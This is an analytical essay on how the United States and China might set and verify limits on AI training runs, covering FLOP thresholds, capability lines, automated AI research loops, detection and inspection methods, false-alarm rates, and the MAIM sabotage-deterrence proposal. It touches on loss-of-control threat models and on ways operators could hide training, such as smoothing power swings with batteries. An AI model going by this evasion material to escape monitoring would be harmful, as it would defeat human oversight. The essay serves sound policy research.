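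Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, is harder to catch. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a twentieth of the amount MIRI would ban, however much compute went into the large model. Distillation mostly spreads existing abilities and does less to create new ones, so failing to catch it matters a great deal if the line is meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, and less if the aim is to prevent superintelligence.

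The total also excludes the computation that reasoning models do when people use them. Epoch AI finds that the cost of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Scher and colleagues write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments will have to control use as well as training. A limit on training therefore has to take effect before such a model exists.

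Finally, companies keep some models for internal use. In principle a size limit covers every model, released or not, but outsiders often rely on what a company releases to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, for instance, had to infer the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores. An unreleased model has no public scores, and a company can use it for AI research without releasing it.

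### Drawing the line at an ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do. They settled for a limit on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

A red line could be based on what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the danger than the number of operations used to train it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. A line at any of these would remain relevant after training methods improved.

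OpenAI has already crossed a line like this, which it had set for itself. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. The model can find previously unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards and released the model, starting with a limited set of organisations. A rival government has less reason than the company to decide that safeguards make such a model acceptable, because whoever holds the model can remove them.

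OpenAI's results also show that the effect of a capability limit would depend heavily on the choice of test. Without its safeguards, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, which both measure whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A treaty that banned models scoring above 90 per cent on ExploitBench would have covered Astra, but the same threshold on ExploitGym would not. OpenAI's previous best model for hacking had scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, so scores on that test rose from well below the threshold to the maximum in a single generation.

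MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives further reasons why abilities make poor red lines. Developers rarely improve one ability in isolation. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so it would be hard to ban progress in AI research without also restricting progress in programming. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can add abilities after testing it, through more training or better tools. A foreign government has the same problems and also has to work from a distance, perhaps relying on stolen emails from engineers who are themselves guessing at what the model will be able to do.

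Testing a model during a training run would give much earlier warning than testing the finished product. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could ask for copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if they found something worrying. This would require a level of access that neither the United States nor China has offered.

### Drawing the line at a practice

Strategists worry most about an automated AI research loop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". They consider it the most plausible route to one country's dominance and a plausible route to a loss of control. If they are right, a red line prohibiting such loops would match the danger very closely.

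The word "fully" in Hendrycks and Khoja's definition of a loop is hard to apply. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips, and its first in which other models played a significant part in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Humans remained in charge, so this was not a loop by that definition, but a government worried about loops could reasonably see it as a step towards one. If a company kept one engineer to approve each experiment that its AI proposed, a lawyer would say the process was not fully autonomous, but a rival's intelligence service might well conclude that it was.

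The two sides also disagree about how much warning a loop would give. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a loop would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. MIRI replies that even on the longer estimate, a state that waits for a loop to begin is waiting until the last possible moment to react. The AI systems that write ordinary software could be moved to AI research with little outward change. I find MIRI's argument stronger, because a state would need some of those months just to be sure of what it was seeing.

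MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres, both of which are easier to observe. But such a line would also hold back many harmless and useful kinds of AI.

Governments could also draw the line at conduct that is easier to define. MIRI's draft limits runs above 10²² FLOP to training methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. Amodei proposed a waiting period between one model and the next, which could be defined as a number of days. But both rules would require someone on site to check compliance.

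### Focal points and small steps

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape Cold War strategy, offered an explanation for why some limits hold better than others. In 1960 he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such an answer a focal point, meaning one that each person picks because they expect the other to pick it too. He later applied the idea to war. Two enemies can keep to "no gas" without ever discussing it, but to keep to "some gas" they would have to negotiate how much, where and against whom.

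By this standard, 10²⁴ FLOP is a weak focal point, because nothing in particular happens at that scale and 10²³ or 10²⁵ would be just as round. A ban on runs larger than any so far stands out more, but it would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse it. The point at which humans are no longer involved in AI research at all is also a natural place to stop, but companies are approaching it gradually.

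A state that can approach a red line gradually can use salami tactics, taking many small steps, none of them worth a response. Schelling compared this to a child who has been told not to go in the water and starts by dipping a foot in. A developer who made each run 20 per cent larger than the last would pass ten times the original size on the thirteenth step, but no single step would seem to justify attacking a datacentre. MIRI sees the same difficulty with AI research, where the help models give researchers grows smoothly. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew quickly in 2026, but it is hard to say in which month a rival should have objected.

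A precise limit helps because each side can at least say when the other has exceeded it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They also want to rule out arguments about motive, so their draft includes a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That would settle the legal question, but a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP still wouldn't be worth a war, and both sides would know that. A precise limit also doesn't prevent disputes about measurement. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding 150 kilotons, while some seismologists thought that American officials were overestimating the size of the explosions.

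### Can a vague line deter?

The MAIM proposal did not define exactly which projects would provoke sabotage, beyond calling them "destabilizing". MIRI considered this the proposal's main weakness, because rivals could neither monitor a line this vague nor communicate it clearly. MIRI also found the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but nobody can tell when to carry out the threat until there are inspections.

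Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does include a line, the automated research loop, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test the threshold. Courts routinely enforce words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law particularly fragile because it is written to avoid such words.

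They do accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans in all areas) as an example. Axios reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified. A state that had threatened to attack over AGI would have had to decide whether Brockman's opinion justified carrying out the threat.

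The point about tax law is a good one. With an exact limit, a developer knows how far it can safely go, and a government that forbids 10²⁴ FLOP should expect a lot of runs at 9.9 × 10²³. But the other comparisons are less convincing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, and the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond. Similarly, Washington doesn't say what it would do if Taiwan were invaded, but an invasion would be easy to recognize. With a research loop, states may not know whether the forbidden thing has happened at all. "Reasonable" works in law because a court decides what it means, usually after hearing both sides. Between two rival powers, the state that feels threatened would decide for itself.

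The comparison of benefit and expected punishment from the first section shows when vagueness helps. If we ignore sabotage and set the value of complying at zero, a state starts a run whenever its benefit B exceeds the expected punishment qC, where q is the chance of punishment and C is its severity, here set at 100. With an exact line, q might be zero below the line and 80 per cent above it, while with a vague line it might be 40 per cent across a wide range of projects. A state that values a project at 30 would avoid the whole range if the line were vague, but would go right up to the limit if it were exact. A state that values the project at 60 would respect the exact line, because it expects to lose 80 by crossing it, but would ignore the vague one, where it expects to lose only 40.

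These figures are invented, and a state known for striking early could make even a vague line frightening. But the figures suggest that a vague line works best when the temptation to cross it is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that superintelligence could let one state seize total geopolitical power, which is about as strong as a temptation could be.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line need not stay vague. The two governments would keep discussing which developments they would not accept, and inspections would later allow finer limits with wider safety margins. This is sensible, and it narrows the disagreement with MIRI, since both would then want a clearer line backed by inspections. But it depends on talks that go well beyond the incident channel Trump and Xi agreed in September. If the talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first, limited acts of sabotage to show the other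 side where the line is. For this to work, the other side would have to recognise a damaged datacentre as a warning rather than the start of a larger attack.

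## Seeing that the line has been crossed

To enforce a limit on training, a state must find its rival's computers and learn what they are being used for. Very large clusters are easy to find, but it is much harder to learn whether their chips are training a new model or running a finished one for customers, because the same chips can do both.

### What outsiders can see

Analysts can recognise a large datacentre on satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that they can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers, which are rare on American commercial buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips needs only air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre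 container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

How much the small sites matter depends on the limit. The table assumes the same speed per chip as the 10,000-chip cluster in the previous section.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
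| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A state that forbids only training runs as large as GPT-6 Astra's has little to fear from clusters that satellites miss, but one enforcing MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP has to worry about any ordinary-looking building that could house 1,000 chips for a month.

Electricity demand becomes less useful as a sign at about the same sizes. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 datacentres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. A foreign government would also need the local utility's help, and a site with its own generators might not show up in the utility's records.

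Images and total power demand cannot distinguish training from ordinary use, because the chips run hot in both cases. Training does make the power load swing up and down, because thousands of chips compute and pause in step. But someone has to measure those swings at or near the site, and the operator can smooth them out with batteries.

Sales records show who owns the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has looked only for large sites and has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could repeat GPT-6 Astra's run in about a month, but no one could hide them because they would draw roughly a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.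 A concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is a more realistic worry, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule one out.

Spies and whistleblowers are outsiders' best hope of learning what the chips are for, since an engineer on the project knows whether it is training a model. Aaron Scher of MIRI ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. But a small project has few people who might talk, and will have fewer as AI takes over more of the research.

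A ban on certain kinds of research, such as an automated AI research loop, would be even harder to police from outside. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether a method still works at large scale takes far more chips, so a secret project would become easier to detect as it approached the level of a leading model.

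### What the operator would have to show

Other methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the datacentre. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would have governments locate existing chips through compulsory reports, supply records, intelligence and inspections. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, and any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would first check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips would eventually take over much of this work. Until those devices exist, inspectors would have ongoing physical access.

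The simplest evidence is a log of which chips ran, for how long and on what task. An accurate log distinguishes training from ordinary use, but operators can falsify logs. Amodo Design, a British company, is developing a check in which an auditor repeats parts of the declared computation and compares the results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that runs in a protected area of the chip and reports whether the chip is being used for training, without revealing the model. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) points out that both methods depend on the inspected party's cooperation and miss hidden datacentres.

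Both countries would also have to trust the chip that makes the report. China has reason to doubt a device designed in California. In 2025, its regulators rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. It leaves open how to check that the declared work is allowed.

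Reinforcement learning makes that check harder, because generating the practice attempts looks like ordinary use of a model. A chip's records could accurately show that it was only running a model, while another part of the datacentre used the model's answers for training. A monitor would therefore have to track where the answers go as well as what the chips are doing.

Inspectors can examine the code and question the staff. There are precedents for this too. The US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done this, so it is unclear how well it would work against a major power with something to hide.

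| Evidence | Can it tell training from ordinary use? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | In use |
| Power demand | Only with close measurement | In use where utilities cooperate |
| Chip sales and inventories | No | Partial records, no international register |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Yes, if well placed | In use, but no international reward scheme for AI |
| Logs, with partial re-runs | Yes, for declared chips | Early tools |
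| Chips that report their own use | In principle, for declared chips | Research and early products |
| On-site inspection | Yes, with access to code and staff | Feasible, but no agreement provides for it |

The methods that best answer the question are the least ready. Free Times reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature for a treaty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) still urges the government to speed up their development.

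### A duty to declare large runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, works through what a modest agreement would need. He imagines that the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set size on the chips the agreement covers. They could train models as large as they liked, but a large run that was undeclared or unmonitored would be a violation. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If something didn't match, the body could ask for access to the site.

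Both countries would gain from fewer surprises, because neither would need to prepare for the worst whenever the other went quiet. Daley says this would appeal to them only if both expected the race to continue and neither believed that a small lead would become permanent. A leading country that expected to win outright would have little reason to warn its rival.

The evidence needed to check a declaration can also reveal secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, an inspector may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From the same evidence, the inspector would also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of yes-or-no reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could store those reports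 and analyse them years later with better AI.

Daley argues that better checking can make an agreement harder to reach. A country that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. Its rival then doubts its compliance more and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis helps the rival detect violations, but it also lets the rival learn more from the same data, so the inspected country becomes more cautious.

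His main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that an inspected country should be able to check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work for a whole monitoring system facing a rival state.

### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the same problem in older forms of arms control. It argues that any agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a dangerous advantage, and that sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

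In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a round that fails. S is the benefit of having an agreement, and the watching state could offer all of it as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, either because it is caught or because its new weapons end the agreement.

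Suppose λ is 20 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. If G, the value of success, is 20, a detection rate of 12.5 per cent is enough to keep the agreement going, but if G is 40, the rate has to be 62.5 per cent. If G is 60, even certain detection is not enough, because the first attempt might succeed before anyone can respond. These numbers are invented, but they show why beliefs about AI matter so much. Leaders who think superintelligence would bring total dominance will put G very high, and no monitoring system could reassure their rivals.

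Inspections raise τ, but they can also show the watching state where and how to attack. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this is why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had no banned programmes left to hide. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. The United States never got enough access to be sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

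Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused such inspections, partly because it feared revealing how low its military stocks had fallen. A large AI cluster is about as visible as a battleship under construction, but its operators can change its use even faster than an aircraft factory could switch to bombers.

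A narrow measurement is sometimes enough to verify compliance. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles allowed American inspectors to place a sensor at one Soviet missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors could also measure neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) says AI gives off no comparable signal, since nothing outside a model shows how it will behave. This is a serious objection to a limit on abilities, but a weaker one to a limit on FLOP, because chips, running time and network traffic can be physically measured.

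Vaynman has taken a more pessimistic view of AI with Tristan Volpe, another political scientist. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military ones. They applied the idea to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They write that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian forms look alike, so inspectors would have to look closely, and both countries use it so widely that a close look would expose secrets well beyond what the inspectors needed to check. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting its most capable AI models could reveal a great deal about its armed forces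 and industry.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

These objections are strongest against a ban on military AI that allows civilian AI. A limit on the FLOP used in a training run would shrink the dead zone, because it would apply to both and inspectors wouldn't need to tell them apart. Inspectors could also count chips without seeing a model's training data. But the dead zone wouldn't disappear, because they would still be working in buildings that may serve an army, an intelligence agency and a company's customers on the same day.

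### Three inspections or seven

No method gives certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963, when they were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites each year.

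The United States at first demanded 20 inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this figure to a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The demand later fell to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union never offered more than three.

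In January the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko had asked how Washington calculated the number of inspections it wanted. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the American negotiator, William Foster, doubted that there was an exact formula and said political judgements came into it. Fedorenko replied that the United States had halved its demand, which showed that the original number had no basis. Foster's practical objection to three inspections was that one would have to be held back until almost the end of the year, leaving only two for the months before.

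Neither the three inspections a year that the Soviets offered nor the seven that the Americans demanded would have come close to ensuring that inspectors visited the site of a secret test. As a rough calculation, suppose there were still 100 unidentified tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. They would have had a 3 per cent chance of visiting the site of any one secret test under the Soviet offer and a 7 per cent chance under the American demand. For five tests in the same year, the chance of visiting at least one site would have been 14 or 31 per cent. Better seismographs and well-chosen sites would have improved these odds. Supporters of a ban thought a modest risk of exposure would deter cheating, while its opponents in the US Senate wanted an ironclad system.

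The Soviet Union had its own reason to keep the number of inspections low. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In July he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections, stayed legal.

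Daley expects the same argument over training runs. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must catch, how reliably and how soon. Engineers can estimate what the instruments will miss, but they can't say how much risk of a miss Washington or Beijing should accept. Opponents of the agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification was hopeless.

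### What an alarm is worth

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can miss cheating but never detects cheating that isn't there. Real monitors do raise false alarms, and when violations are rare, most of their alarms can be false.

Suppose two countries have 200 large clusters between them and 2 are breaking the limit. A monitoring system catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent clusters. On average it will produce

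- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms, and
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms.

On average, 1.8 of 11.7 alarms are real, so any particular alarm has about a 15 per cent chance of being real. A state that attacked every flagged datacentre would hit around ten compliant sites and still have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one violating site.

The number of alarms doesn't help much either. Even if both countries complied fully, the system would raise about 10 alarms, and chance would often push the total to 12 or more. A government could hardly tell from the total whether there had been two violations or none.

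For 95 per cent of this system's alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. A follow-up check is more realistic. If a second, independent test had the same error rates, about 77 per cent of the clusters that failed both would be breaking the rules. But the two tests together would catch only 81 per cent of violations, and whatever caused an error in one might well cause an error in the other. An unusual but legal workload, for example, could produce suspicious readings on both a power meter and a network monitor.

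An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask for records or send inspectors, but not to use force. False alarms also weaken assurance, because a government that expected an attack after every alarm would gain little safety by complying. If the system checked each cluster monthly and its errors were independent, an innocent cluster would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

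### How much time is left

Follow-up checks take time, and a training run may finish before they do. The 50,000-chip cluster in the first section would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the limit were 10²⁶, the run would cross it on day 58, with 42 days to go. If analysts then needed two weeks to notice, inspectors two weeks to rule out a mistake and leaders a week to decide, the state would have one week left to act. A run that finished 26 days after crossing the limit would end before the state could act.

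The decision could easily take a week. In October 1962, Kennedy took six days from his first briefing on the Soviet missiles in Cuba to announce a naval blockade, even though he had clear photographs of them. Evidence about a training run would probably be more ambiguous. The developer would also be saving copies of the model throughout the run, and a copy from the last week might be nearly as useful as the finished version. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

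New construction gives earlier notice. A large datacentre takes many months to build, and satellites can follow the work. But construction shows only that a country will be able to carry out a large run. Once the chips are installed, the operator can switch them from serving customers to training quickly and without changing the outside of the building.

A duty to declare runs in advance would help, because an undeclared run would be a violation from its first day instead of from the day it passed the limit. Monitors would still have to recognise it as a large training run. Daley wants continuous reports during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, which would shorten the two weeks spent noticing and the two weeks spent checking. Both measures depend on the cooperative methods that are still being developed.

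### The case for optimism

Optimists reply that large-scale AI is unusually easy to watch. Its chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and on fast memory that only three companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. A secret factory for leading chips is not feasible today, and a visible one that refused inspection would be hard to supply.

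If that tracking worked, hidden clusters would mainly be a problem in the agreement's first years. Governments would have to find the chips that already existed, but no one could secretly add new ones. Epoch AI used public information to trace more than three-quarters of the world's leading chips to their owners. Intelligence agencies, which can also intercept messages and recruit informants, should be able to do better.

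Better records would also make alarms more trustworthy. Suppose investigators used chip records and informants to narrow the 200 clusters to 5 suspects, including both guilty ones. The same test would then produce 1.8 true alarms and 0.15 false ones, so 92 per cent of its alarms would be real. Investigators might leave a guilty cluster off the list, but a short list of suspects would still help far more than a small improvement in the test.

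This makes a good case for a high limit in the next few years. A run on GPT-6 Astra's scale needs around 100,000 chips and months of work, and a state would struggle to hide it from a determined rival. The case for a low limit is much weaker, and it gets weaker with time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, in two years a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips will be able to do what 90,000 can do today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before chip tracking does, and their study doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, which nobody tracks.

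## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that detects a forbidden training run still has to stop it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China do this by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

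*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends more than sabotage. It also recommends that the United States keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and invest enough in AI and chipmaking to avoid falling behind.

### The argument in five steps

1. A bid for AI dominance threatens every rival, however it turns out. If the leading state keeps control of its AI, it can dominate the others. If it loses control, they suffer the catastrophe too.
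2. Rivals will see the bid coming, because it needs very large datacentres and a large staff, and spies can watch both.
3. AI projects are easy to disrupt and expensive to protect.
4. Governments understand all this, or soon will.
5. So no state makes the bid, because each expects its rivals to wreck the project before it pays off.

The first step depends on how quickly one country could pull ahead. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, and much earlier in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would give one country total control. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the trailing country might steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to stay safe. In a comment below their article, a defender of the proposal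 replies that the danger is the gap between the two countries' abilities, which an automated AI research loop could quickly widen.

The second step faces the monitoring problems described in the previous section. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state may miss a real bid for superintelligence, or mistake normal work for one and attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any AI race. They are right, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a plan under which states attack based on what they observe.

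On the fourth step, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. The idea seems to be spreading in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the defence think tank CNAS, advises the government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI.

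The third step is the most disputed, because the threat is only as good as the sabotage.

### From spying to war

The proposal arranges possible responses as an escalation ladder, from quiet measures to open war. A state can start with the milder measures and give its rival several chances to back down. MIRI points out that a ladder is also useful because the attacker doesn't know whether milder methods will work and has to try them to find out whether it needs harsher ones.

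| Rung | What it does to the target | Denial or punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reveals the project, and may yield a stolen copy of the model | Denial, if theft closes the gap |
| Covert sabotage | Sets the project back without an open dispute | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Sets the project back and shows that the attacker is willing to go further | Mostly denial |
| Physical strikes on datacentres or their power supply | Destroys equipment that the wider economy also uses | Both |
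| Wider hostilities | Harms things that have nothing to do with AI | Punishment |

Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has drawn up a longer list that includes assassinations and the use of nuclear weapons.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote the CNAS report, puts the options in a similar order. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he would try infiltration or a cyberattack first, since these might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls bombing the final and most dangerous option, so the headline makes him sound much more in favor of it than he is.

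In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned datacentres. The attack confirms that datacentres are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war and struck sites in third countries, which is a much smaller step than bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

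### A description or a policy?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM both as a situation that largely exists already and as a policy. They say major powers can already cripple each other's AI projects, and would want to if a rival came close to dominance. This requires no treaty, and Barnett and Scher agree that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. The policy is to preserve this situation by leaving projects open to disruption, and to make the threats more predictable.

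Combining description with recommendation has drawn criticism. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's online announcement of the paper, complained that it presented a desired outcome as inevitable, as if to make it come true. The description also lacks direct evidence. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody could yet observe sabotage or threats of it, apart from export controls. Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Defenders can answer that no project has come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, which may be true but would make MAIM a prediction about the future.

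Delaney has tried to put odds on the prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent).
- If so, China will attack, and delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

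Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that threats and attacks will slow AI by six months or more, but the second claim already includes a delay of that length. On these figures, the chance of a six-month delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives up the race. The probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and modest changes to them change the result considerably. The product would be 51 per cent if each were 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

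Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium, which they reject because nothing would hold states to it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and prevent cheating. This is a good argument against a bare promise, but a weaker one against treaty drafts that include inspections and penalties.

The other alternative is to race for a monopoly. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that such a programme assumes rivals will accept permanent weakness or a risk of extinction when they could act to prevent both. The programme would also be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, which worked in secret during a war, because it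 would need enormous datacentres that any rival could photograph from space.

### How long would sabotage delay a project?

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, argues that sabotage would probably slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and regularly save copies of the model, so if they discover interference, they can go back to the last good copy. If they notice an attack ten days after it begins, they lose about ten days of work, plus the time it takes to find and fix the weakness. To delay the project by a year this way, an attacker would have to succeed more than 30 times against a target that learned from each attempt.

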